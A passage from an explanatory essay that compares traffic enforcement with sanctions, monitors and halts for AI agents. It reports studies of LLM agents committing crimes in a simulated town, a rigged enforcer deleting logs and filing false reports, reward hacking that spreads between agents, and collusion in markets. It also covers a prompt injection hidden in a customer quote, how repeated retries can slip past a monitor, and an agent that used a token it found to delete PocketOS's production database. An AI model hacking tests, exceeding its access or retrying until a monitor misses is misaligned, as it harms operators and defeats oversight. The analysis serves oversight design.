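The third study let agents report from anywhere, and reports rose to about a third of crimes. Over five runs of two game days for each condition, there were 154 crimes when proof was uncertain and 118 when it came from the record. Agents other than Anchor committed 28 of the 154 and 11 of the 118. The study had no version without sanctions, so it can't show whether sanctions reduced crime. As a rough comparison, the towns without enforcement in the second study had 12.7 crimes per game day, while the towns in this study had 15.4 with uncertain proof and 11.8 with proof from the record.

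The same agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, with a median gap of one game hour, which usually meant its next turn. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend. Anchor, which received 54 of the sanctions, committed a crime about every two hours on average, so another crime would probably have followed most of them even if they had slowed it down. But the median gap of one hour suggests that the sanctions did not slow it down.

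Hyland-Wood and colleagues also compared the gain from crime with the expected penalty. An agent gained 80 Influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 with proof from the record and 34 with uncertain proof, both less than the gain. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 in the first case and 500 in the second. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore have kept offending, as Becker's theory predicts. This makes the 49 repeat crimes weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem, though a bigger penalty might not have deterred an agent instructed to seek conflict.

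Sanctions also led to retaliation against the agents that reported crimes. Offenders committed 61 crimes against them in the second study and 32 in the third. By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round of a cooperation game and the punishment it gave out in the next. The retaliation in the town may be due more to Anchor's profile than to a general tendency of agents to retaliate.

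### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, a single honest program enforced the rules. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which, Org C, ran the platform. Org C, whose agents included Anchor, refused criminal acts, kept the only log and judged every report.

There were no crimes in five runs while Org C was honest. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete those crimes from the log and file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Its agents committed 71 crimes, all by Anchor. Of these, 39 were against Org C's own agents, and more than half of the victims' losses were within Org C. Org C upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents and all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions.

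In the deterrence formula, d was zero for Org C's agents. The other two organisations' agents could be sanctioned only when they were innocent, so obeying the rules did not protect them.

The same cheats produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs on a system in which each organisation checked every action for itself. An agent's action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused's found the crime in the record.

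The agents did little about the dishonest host except complain. Those outside Org C filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They didn't retaliate, and no agent proposed removing any of Org C's agents. A provider that judges its own sanctions therefore can't count on the agents to expose its mistakes, which is one more reason to give the agents' operators an independent appeal.

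All four studies used one model, and one agent prompted to seek conflict committed most of the crimes. Each version had only three to five runs, so the researchers did no significance tests. They were also testing their own product, since two of them designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed the rules for refusing actions. They registered their plans in advance and published every run, which leaves less room for selective reporting. But when the software refused crimes, their absence followed from the design, and the agents had no way to attack the software.

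### Cheating that spreads

A sanction might still be useful if other agents learned from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond to a teammate's cheating. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so no honest solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to stop and report a problem they could not solve.

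Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. That rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. When another AI model reviewed the teammates' code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

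One experiment tested something close to a public penalty. Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating teammate. The share of agents that copied the cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Since the line reported both the reversal and the penalty, it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning. In another experiment, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 to 12 after one warning and to two after a second.

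Cheating can also spread far from its source. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, which may be why rejection alone has so little effect. Traffic fines don't have this side effect, because drivers already know how to speed. An operator that publicises its sanctions should therefore describe the rule an agent broke but withhold the code it used. The agents here were all working on programming problems that nobody could solve honestly, and agents may be less likely to copy a cheat when honest work can succeed.

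### Fines that reduced collusion

Sanctions worked much better in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents run competing firms that each made the same two products. In every round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and the total supply determined the price. The firms could collude without communicating by each specialising in a different product.

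The study compared markets with no rules, markets where the agents' prompts forbade collusion, and markets where software enforced the ban. The software checked production figures for signs of collusion and responded first with a warning, then with fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally with a temporary suspension. Each round, both agents received a notice of their status and how to return to good standing.

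| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced ban | 5.6% |

Each row covers 90 runs across six combinations of models. The average level of collusion fell in all six when software enforced the ban. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the fall didn't come mainly from removing offenders from the market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties to satisfy a version of Becker's condition, in which the chance of enforcement multiplied by the loss must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. Their agents also had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine reduced what they were pursuing. Anchor, whose goal was conflict, lost only Influence. The market software also detected violations itself, whereas the town relied on victims to report them.

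The study measured collusion with much the same statistics that the software used to detect it, so the result may partly reflect agents learning to stay under the software's thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, which fits with less collusion, but some of that drop came from the fines. The notices may also have changed the agents' behaviour by explaining what the software checked for, and the study did not test notices without fines.

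### How a penalty can reach an agent

A penalty could affect an agent's behaviour through the text it reads while it works, the notes it keeps between tasks, the training of its model, or the person or company that runs it.

A penalty described in an agent's prompt can change its behaviour, but not always in the intended direction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800.

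When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and didn't mention a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose one only 34% of the time. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so an unlikely fine of the same amount made violating it cheaper on average. With a likely fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100%. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48% when the prompt mentioned the small fine, while five of the other models stayed at 100%. Adding a small fine can apparently lead some models to treat a requirement as a cost to weigh against the savings from breaking it.

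News of another company's fine, by contrast, raised compliance. With a more neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. Each test was a single decision repeated about 25 times, and none of the agents was itself sanctioned. Still, an operator can easily test whether its own model responds to such a notice before relying on one.

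If an agent keeps no memory between tasks, its operator can give it a file of past sanctions to read, but notes convey less than a full conversation. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. Among fresh agents given only an earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated. The effect of a sanction may fade in a similar way when it is passed on through notes, unless they state exactly what the agent must not do.

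A developer can build the penalty into a model's training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Without a penalty, the programs learned to keep prices high. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from a program's reward each time its price exceeded the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

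The deterrence formula also applies here. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows, in a mathematical model of training, that a fine can remove hidden cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work (d > f). Penalties in training can also teach a model to conceal a violation instead of avoiding it. A fine on an agent already in use doesn't retrain its model. Somebody would have to collect the violations and train on them.

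In the simulated town, an operator fined for Anchor's crimes could have deleted the lines in Anchor's profile that called for conflict. None of these experiments fined an operator, so the best evidence for fining operators is the research on drivers, which suggests that prompt and likely penalties work better than large ones.

The operator's response also depends on how many of its fines are wrong. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions and commits one violation each day, and the monitor has the error rates that Anthropic reported. At $50 per flag, the operator pays an average of $200 a day for harmless actions and $41.50 for the violation. Correcting the agent's behaviour would cut the bill by only 17%, while using the agent half as much would cut it by half. So although the (d − f)F incentive is strong for each action, the cheapest response is to give the agent less work. For the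 fines to encourage safer agents rather than just less use of them, someone would have to check the flags before charging for them, or the monitor would have to flag far fewer harmless actions.

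## Stopping an act before it happens

Unlike a fine, a halt works whether or not an AI agent minds being penalised. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about access controls, the systems that restrict who may use which files and tools. Designers built these controls for people, assuming that users act fairly slowly and that audits and real-world consequences can deter them, but neither assumption holds for agents.

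The closest traffic equivalent of a blocked action is a speed limiter.

### Three kinds of speed limiter

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) finds the local speed limit from a satellite position and a digital map, from a camera that reads road signs, or from both. It then either warns the driver or stops the car from accelerating past the limit. Both types differ from the older governors on lorries, which hold a vehicle to one top speed everywhere (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024, *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*). A governor set to 65 mph, for example, allows a lorry to do 65 on a 25 mph street.

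| Kind | What happens at the limit | How the driver can go faster | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A sound, vibration or visual warning | Ignore the warning | New cars in the EU |
| Overridable | The car stops accelerating | Press a button or the pedal, for a limited time | New York City's fleet, about half of London's buses |
| Binding | The vehicle stops accelerating at a fixed speed | No way to do so | Lorry fleets |

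The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers may choose a system that warns the driver or one that controls the car's speed, and the driver remains mostly responsible for keeping to the limit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) requires that drivers be able to switch the system off, but it comes back on each time they start the car. The system must recognise a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. If it is only assuming a limit, it must display a question mark beside the number.

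The annex also forbids the system to keep records of speeding beyond what it needs to function. An EU car can therefore discourage speeding without collecting evidence against its driver. Claude Code, by contrast, counts each block against the agent. Hughes (2026) reports in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* that the EU could go further than warnings and introduce satellite-controlled limits as early as 2030.

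### Limiters for repeat speeders

American lawmakers have made the limiter a sanction. The District of Columbia passed the first such law in February 2024, and on 1 July 2026 Virginia became the first state to fully implement one, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. Virginia's judges can order a limiter after a conviction for driving at more than 100 miles per hour. The order covers every car the offender has permission to drive. Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that about 100 drivers have received one so far.

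Each time the driver starts the car, Virginia's device lets them exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice. Washington State's law, which takes effect in January 2029, will allow three overrides a month, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. In New York City, drivers caught speeding 16 times in 12 months will have to fit a limiter for at least a year. That period rises to two years for a second offence within ten years and three years for a third within 15, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"*.

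The case for these laws starts with drivers whom penalties do not deter. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026), a case study by an American road safety institute, describes the limiter as a tool for drivers whose behaviour repeated enforcement has not reliably changed. Suspending their licences often fails too. Mari Leavitt, who sponsored Washington's law, told Fortune that about three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway. A limiter stops offenders from speeding but still lets them drive to work, and Hurd reports that they tend to choose it over a licence restricted to commuting.

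Virginia sensibly divides the decision between person and machine. A judge decides which drivers must have a speed-limiting device, and the device then blocks thousands of attempts to speed without human review. An AI provider could similarly have a person decide that an agent may no longer delete files and have software block each attempt.

### What limiters achieve and where they go wrong

New York's Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS) fitted about 500 city vehicles with speed limiters that drivers could override. Yahoodik and colleagues, most of them at a US Department of Transportation research centre, analysed 270 of these vehicles and found that time spent driving more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%. The difference between these vehicles and matched ones without limiters was similar. The reduction was about 50% on 25 mph roads and 82% on 50 mph roads. Speed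 cameras on the 25 mph roads use the same threshold, so they may already have discouraged some of the worst speeding there.

A separate group of 130 vehicles with histories of speeding spent 49% less time speeding, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026), but that comparison covers only the month before activation and the month after. The evaluation measured speeding, not crashes, and all the drivers used vehicles that their employer tracked. Private drivers might respond differently, but they would be no more able to accelerate past the device's limit.

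Some speeding remained because the limiter cuts acceleration but never brakes, so a car can still coast downhill above the limit or enter a slower zone at its previous speed. Drivers can also press a button that overrides the limiter for 15 seconds. Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported that drivers pressed it hundreds of times in the city's first trial, which covered 50 vehicles. DCAS said that most presses seemed to come in the early weeks, as drivers got used to the device. The vehicles stayed within the programme's speed settings 99% of the time, so the button did little to weaken the limiter.

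Wrong speed limits are a more serious problem. To gain EU approval, a system must show the right limit for at least 90% of a 250-mile test route, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tried three cars on real roads and also checked them at each change of limit:

| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, at changes |
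|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 98% | 90% |
| Worst of three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The worst car would pass the EU's test, which scores by distance, yet it was wrong at about one speed-limit change in four. Thatcham thinks most drivers would not trust a system that performs so poorly, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. England's variable-speed cameras also had a good average despite errors that clustered around changes in the limit.

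The more strictly a device enforces a speed limit, the more accurate its reading of that limit needs to be. An advisory system with the wrong limit only beeps unnecessarily, but Virginia's devices cap the car's speed. Some drivers there have reported that satellite positioning placed their car on the wrong road, and Hurd gives the example of a 65 mph highway beside a 35 mph street. If the device placed a car on the street when it was on the highway, the override would raise the cap only to 40 mph for 30 seconds, leaving the driver far slower than the surrounding traffic.

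### How agent monitors halt

A monitor that checks an agent's action before it runs can block the action, hold it while the agent reconsiders, end the run, or leave the decision to a person. RATION, a system from researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two universities, uses both blocks and holds.

Before a task begins, a language model turns the user's request into explicit rules, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer. It also selects the list of tools that agents normally use for that kind of task. A conventional program then checks every action. If an action breaks an explicit rule or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the program blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.

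RATION also sets soft limits on the total number of tool calls, the number that change data or involve a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. It normally sets each limit at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. When an action would exceed a soft limit, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by 50%.

If the limit is 20 tool calls, the monitor intervenes at the 21st call and raises the limit to 30. It intervenes again at the 31st, 46th and 68th calls, so it holds a run of 100 calls four times. A firm stop at 20 calls would have ended about 5% of harmless runs. Soft limits are useful for interrupting a mistaken plan, but an agent that persists can get past any number of them.

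Du and colleagues illustrate both responses with an agent that has to process a customer's quote and email an acknowledgement. An attacker has hidden instructions in the quote that tell the agent to send it to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. RATION blocks the email because the recipient is not the one the user named. The agent's extra actions later exceed a soft limit, and RATION then puts the agent on hold. After the hold, the agent abandons the attacker's instructions and finishes the original job.

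On one benchmark, AgentDyn, attacks of this kind succeeded 53.7% of the time with no defence. Explicit rules reduced that to 9.1%, the tool list to 5.9%, and the soft limits to 1.4%. Adding the soft limits also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, although some of that difference may be due to chance. A rival defence, Tool Filter, which restricts the tools an agent can use, stopped every attack on AgentDyn but also stopped every legitimate task.

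Claude Code sometimes blocks a command to get better information about it. According to Anthropic, if the agent proposes to delete whatever folder a variable refers to and the monitor can't determine which folder that is, the monitor blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the exact path written out, which lets the monitor assess what the command would delete.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and users can't change these limits. The total accumulates over the whole session and resets only when it triggers a pause. The software can end the agent's turn if Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict ten times in a row, but repeated blocks don't end an unattended run.

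That is convenient if the blocks were mistakes, but risky if the agent keeps trying variations of a dangerous action. If the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's own test, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 61% after five. Codex limits this risk by ending the agent's turn after three consecutive refusals.

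An agent can also hand over to a person before it is blocked. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a level of autonomy at which the agent acts within set boundaries and refers a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This helps only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, because an agent that confidently misunderstands its task will carry on.

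### When to halt without asking anyone

A monitor rarely knows for certain that an action is a violation. Let p be the probability that it is, H the harm that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of halting a harmless action. Letting the action run has an expected cost of pH. Halting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the halt is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

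pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose an agent is about to delete data worth $10,000, and a needless interruption would cost $50. The threshold is 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, so the monitor should block the deletion even if there is only a one-in-200 chance that it is a violation. Suspending the operator's account instead would cost $20,000 if the operator is innocent, which raises the threshold to 20,000/30,000, or about 67%.

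At Anthropic's published error rates, about 17% of its monitor's blocks would be correct if one action in 1,000 were dangerous. That is more than accurate enough to justify the $50 interruption but far too inaccurate to justify the suspension, so a flag can be sufficient grounds for stopping an action without being sufficient grounds for any penalty for attempting it.

Changing either cost can move the threshold a long way:

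| Response | Cost if wrong (C) | Harm prevented (H) | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the final deletion | $0.10 | $10,000 | 0.001% |
| Block the deletion | $50 | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| Block a deletion that is easy to undo | $50 | $200 | 20% |
| Suspend the account | $20,000 | $10,000 | 67% |
| Suspend the account, preventing three deletions | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |

The formula assumes that a halt prevents all of the harm and that stopping a real violation has no downside. It also needs an estimate of H, which may be hard to make when an agent runs an unfamiliar command. An operator could start with rough categories, such as data with a backup and data without one.

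A monitor can also ask a person to decide. Let A be the loss from asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and suppose for now that the person always decides correctly. Asking is better than letting the action run if A is less than pH, and better than halting it if A is less than (1 − p)C. The monitor should therefore ask when p lies between A/H and 1 − A/C.

If reviewing a suspension costs $100, the monitor should refer the decision to a person whenever p is between 1% and 99.5%, which covers almost every case with any real suspicion. If the only reviewer is asleep and the delay raises the cost to $2,000, the range narrows to between 20% and 90%. A $100 outside review is never worthwhile for the $50 block, because it costs more than the mistake it might prevent.

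Asking a user who is already at the keyboard could cost much less, perhaps $1. That seems to favour asking about nearly everything only if the answers are reliable, and people who approve dozens of harmless commands in a row tend to stop reading them. Software should therefore handle most blocks alone and ask only when the user has information it lacks, such as whether a customer agreed to a transfer.

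### Why a hold needs less proof than a sanction

A hold costs more the longer it lasts. If an idle agent costs its operator $50 an hour, a one-hour hold on the $10,000 deletion requires a probability of only 0.5%. A day-long hold costs $1,200 and requires about 11%. A 400-hour hold, nearly 17 days, costs as much as the suspension and requires the same 67%.

A provider that holds an agent on weak evidence should set a deadline for someone to find stronger evidence or release the agent. Otherwise a brief precaution can become a suspension that nobody decided to impose. Criminal law also requires stronger evidence for more serious measures. An American police officer can briefly stop a driver on reasonable suspicion, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict her.

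A fair sanction also requires proof that the operator was at fault, whereas a monitor can stop a deletion after judging only that it would do harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a transfer of customer data is unauthorised and, if it is, a 50% chance that an attacker caused it despite all reasonable precautions by the operator. The monitor should stop the transfer, but the chance that the operator deserves a penalty is only 45%.

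A correct block does not have to count against anyone. When a speed limiter correctly holds a driver at 25 mph, she has not committed an offence. If every block brings an agent closer to suspension, however, each one is a small part of a lasting sanction, so the provider should apply the stricter standard before adding it to the total.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

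The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send one deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, deleting the database and its backups within nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers. Railway later recovered the data, according to its own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

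A person watching the agent could not have stopped this command in time. No one could cancel it once Railway had received it, and people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds to judge even a briefly described action.

An approval prompt before the command would have given the user time to consider it, but the user might still have approved it, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A monitor might have done better. Claude Code's current rules block the agent from deleting a database that it didn't create and the user didn't name, but PocketOS was using a different tool.

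Railway already had a more dependable safeguard. Customers who deleted a database through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. Commands sent directly by software, which can act far faster than a person, had no such delay. After the incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to those commands (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

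The outage would still have started, but the delay would have let the company end it by reversing the deletion. A delay also requires much less of users than a prompt does, because they only have to notice within two days that the product has stopped working, rather than recognise a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

A delay inconveniences most customers so little that Railway can apply it to every deletion without estimating p for each one. The company could also have prevented this deletion with a token restricted to the staging environment, which would not have worked on the live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, likewise blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

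### Halts that do damage

Even a 48-hour delay before deletion can harm customers. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer reports that they deleted a service and then could not start a replacement, because the old data still counted towards the account's storage limit. The reply was that customers could not skip the wait themselves. Railway could exempt held data from the limit, or let a person skip the wait by logging in again and confirming the deletion. It would have to withhold the second option from ordinary access tokens, or an agent could use it too.

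Blocking an action in the middle of a task can do more harm than blocking the whole task. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $900 and the monitor then blocks the next step, which would have marked the invoice as paid. Another agent finds the invoice still open and pays it again. The monitor checks each action separately and allows both payments, and the second $900 is lost because of the one step it blocked.

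Database engineers avoid this problem by grouping related steps into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. A monitor can then check the whole group before the first step runs. Grouping doesn't work when the steps involve separate organisations, since a bank won't cancel a payment just because another company's software didn't record it. The operator then needs a way to repair the damage, such as requesting a refund, and the monitor should alert a person whenever it stops a task partway.

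Other systems may also depend on the halted agent. If 50 purchasing agents rely on one agent for stock figures, stopping it could interrupt all of them. If each interruption costs $50, a wrong halt costs $2,500, and the probability of a $10,000 harm needed to justify halting rises from 0.5% to 20%. A monitor that accounts only for the agent it is halting will halt far too readily, so the operator has to tell it what depends on each agent.

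In safety-critical work, wrongly stopping an agent may do more harm than the violation. Suppose an agent controls ventilation in a hospital and tries to change a setting that its rules protect. If stopping the agent entirely could cause $1 million of harm and the change would cause $10,000, the monitor would need to be 99% sure before stopping it. The monitor should have a gentler option, such as refusing the change while keeping the current settings. Similarly, New York's and Virginia's speed limiters withhold acceleration but never apply the brakes, because a car that stops suddenly in traffic is dangerous.

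The designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. Claude Code refuses any action that its monitor hasn't judged, which is reasonable for software development, where the work can usually wait. If the hospital's monitor followed the same rule, a lost network connection could leave the agent unable to respond to a fire. When a speed assistance system fails, the EU requires it to show a warning light, and the driver carries on driving. An agent has no such fallback unless the operator provides one, so the hospital would need a simple backup controller or a staff member who could take over within seconds.

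## How drivers and enforcers game the system

A speed camera measures speed at one point, and many drivers know where that point is, whereas a speed limiter acts on a car wherever it goes.

### Braking for the camera

De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, compared speeds on two Belgian motorways before and after cameras went up. They measured at five points on each road, from 3 km before the camera to 3.8 km beyond it. Average speed fell by 6.4 km/h at the camera and hardly changed elsewhere. Drivers braked abruptly, passed the camera and sped up again.

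Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up again once past it, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. Marciano et al. (2015) trace the name to a 1997 paper by Elvik and cite two studies in which the average speed was the same 500 metres after a camera as 500 metres before it. Recordings from inside cars suggest that the effect can cover an even shorter distance. *Influence area of speed cameras* (Srinivas and Swamy, 2018) reports that a small sample of British drivers slowed by about 3 km/h over the last 180 metres before a camera and regained that speed within 170 metres after it. *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (Amancio, Gadda and colleagues, 2024) reports an average drop of only 0.69 km/h around the camera, across 116 trips by 13 drivers in Curitiba, Brazil. In some conditions the drivers barely slowed but still accelerated afterwards.

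Sudden braking near cameras might itself cause crashes. CMT's *Here's What Drivers Actually Do When They Encounter Speed Cameras* (2026) found no significant rise in hard braking in a school zone in Kenmore, Washington, after the cameras began enforcing the limit 24 hours a day. CMT sells driving data to public agencies. Drivers in Kenmore also pass signs and flashing lights well before the camera, so they have little reason to brake hard.

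Better evidence comes from *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014), which pooled 15 studies of speed cameras. Crashes fell by about 20%, with smaller reductions further from the camera. Drivers did brake for cameras and accelerate afterwards, but Høye found no sign that this made speeds or crashes worse overall. How much the braking matters depends on why the camera is there. Slowing down only near the camera achieves most of the aim at a dangerous junction, but very little of it on a motorway, where the aim is to lower speeds for many kilometres.

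Drivers once had to learn each camera's position for themselves, but phone apps and satnavs now give them all the locations, as the camera maker Sensys Gatso points out. Several countries also require warning signs. Drivers can therefore tell where they can speed without being caught by a camera.

### Timing the whole stretch

An average-speed system uses two cameras, often many kilometres apart. Each records when a car passes, and software divides the distance by the time taken.

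Suppose the cameras are 15 km apart and the limit is 110 km/h. A driver who keeps to the limit takes at least 8 minutes 11 seconds. If she drives the first 14 km at 130, she must slow to 35 km/h for the last kilometre to avoid a fine, and she will arrive no sooner than if she had obeyed the limit.

The Belgian researchers also studied this kind of enforcement, in De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues' *Automated section speed control on motorways* (2014). The limit was 120 km/h in both studies:

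| Effect | Single cameras | Average-speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in average speed where enforced | 6.4 km/h | 5.8 km/h |
| Fall in the odds of speeding | 80% | 74% |
| Fall in the odds of speeding by more than 10% | 86% | 86% |
| Effect before and after the enforced place | Little or none | Speeds also fell |

The two systems had similar effects where they measured speed, but average-speed cameras measure it over a much longer distance and also seem to prevent more crashes. Høye found a 30% reduction in all crashes and a 56% reduction in those that killed or seriously injured someone, based on only four studies. The RAC Foundation's *Effectiveness of average speed cameras* found that fatal and serious collisions in Great Britain fell by 36% after allowing for wider trends.

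New South Wales used average-speed cameras only on heavy vehicles until May 2025, when it began testing them on cars. In the first month, when most speeding drivers received only a warning letter, the cameras caught one car in 143. In July, the first month of fines, they caught one in 276, according to the NSW Government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved*.

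A year later, a transport official claimed a 76% improvement in compliance and fewer than 2,200 offences a month, according to the NRMA's *NSW average speed camera trial*. The article gives no baseline for the 76%, and 2,200 is only about 5% below the 2,310 fines issued in July 2025, so most of the improvement may have come at the start. *Regional roads, e-bikes and speed cameras targeted* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the state's new road safety plan will consider using the cameras more widely for cars.

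Even an average can miss dangerous driving. Someone who stops for coffee between the two cameras can speed for the rest of the way.

### Selling licence points

Drivers can also avoid a penalty after a camera has caught them. In much of Australia, owners can name someone else as the driver, so an owner close to losing his licence can pay a stranger to take the demerit points.

Drivers in Canberra pay other people as much as A$500 per demerit point to take the blame for their offences, WhichCar reports, citing the Canberra Times. One man who already faced a three-month suspension paid A$1,200 for someone else to take the blame for a phone offence. In the first half of 2026, car owners in the Australian Capital Territory made 23,792 declarations that they had not been driving, about 12% more than the 2025 rate. Many of these are probably true, since people lend their cars, and the total doesn't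 show how many are false.

The NSW Government's *Demerit point abusers to feel the full Force of the law* describes a more organised case. A government taskforce found 30 licence holders linked to one address in Rosebery, Sydney, who had collected more than 2,000 demerit points between them, or about 67 each. The taskforce suspended more than 50 repeat offenders, including French nationals linked to the address. It also found that up to 40,000 of the people whom vehicle owners had named as drivers were unknown to Australian authorities, and that some of their details may have come from the dark web.

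Since March 2025 the state has required more long-term visitors to hold a local licence, so that their points count against a licence they could lose. A bill described by the NSW Parliament would let officials move points back to the person who first received the penalty if the named driver turned out to be innocent. The trade continued despite these measures. Smy's *Facebook groups still illegally selling driver's licence demerit points* describes a Facebook page that opened in April 2025 and offered to deal with fines from anywhere in the country.

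Drivers can satisfy the measurement without making the road any safer. The radar records a legal speed for a driver who brakes for the camera, and the licence register shows few points for one who buys his way out of a suspension.

### Chicago's yellow lights

Cities can also let a measurement stop serving its purpose, and they have a reason to, because they keep the fines. Chicago used to tell Redflex, its red-light camera contractor, to reject any violation where the yellow light had lasted less than three seconds, according to DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014). When Xerox took over the cameras, the city let it accept violations with yellows of 2.9 seconds.

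Chicago lowered the shortest yellow light for which it would issue a red-light ticket and did not announce the change, which led to 77,000 additional tickets at $100 each. The headline of ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets* attributes them to shorter yellow lights, but the city changed the rule for issuing tickets, not the lights. Many of the ticketed drivers may have entered the junction well after the light turned red, in which case another tenth of a second of yellow would not have helped them.

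The Chicago Tribune presented the decision as cynical, but Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) disputed that. The change brought in up to $7.7 million. The city restored the three-second minimum that September, and the mayor said he would not rule out refunds.

Many traffic engineers thought that even three seconds was too short, according to WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* A common engineering formula gives the time a driver needs on a level road:

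yellow time = reaction time + speed / (2 × braking rate)

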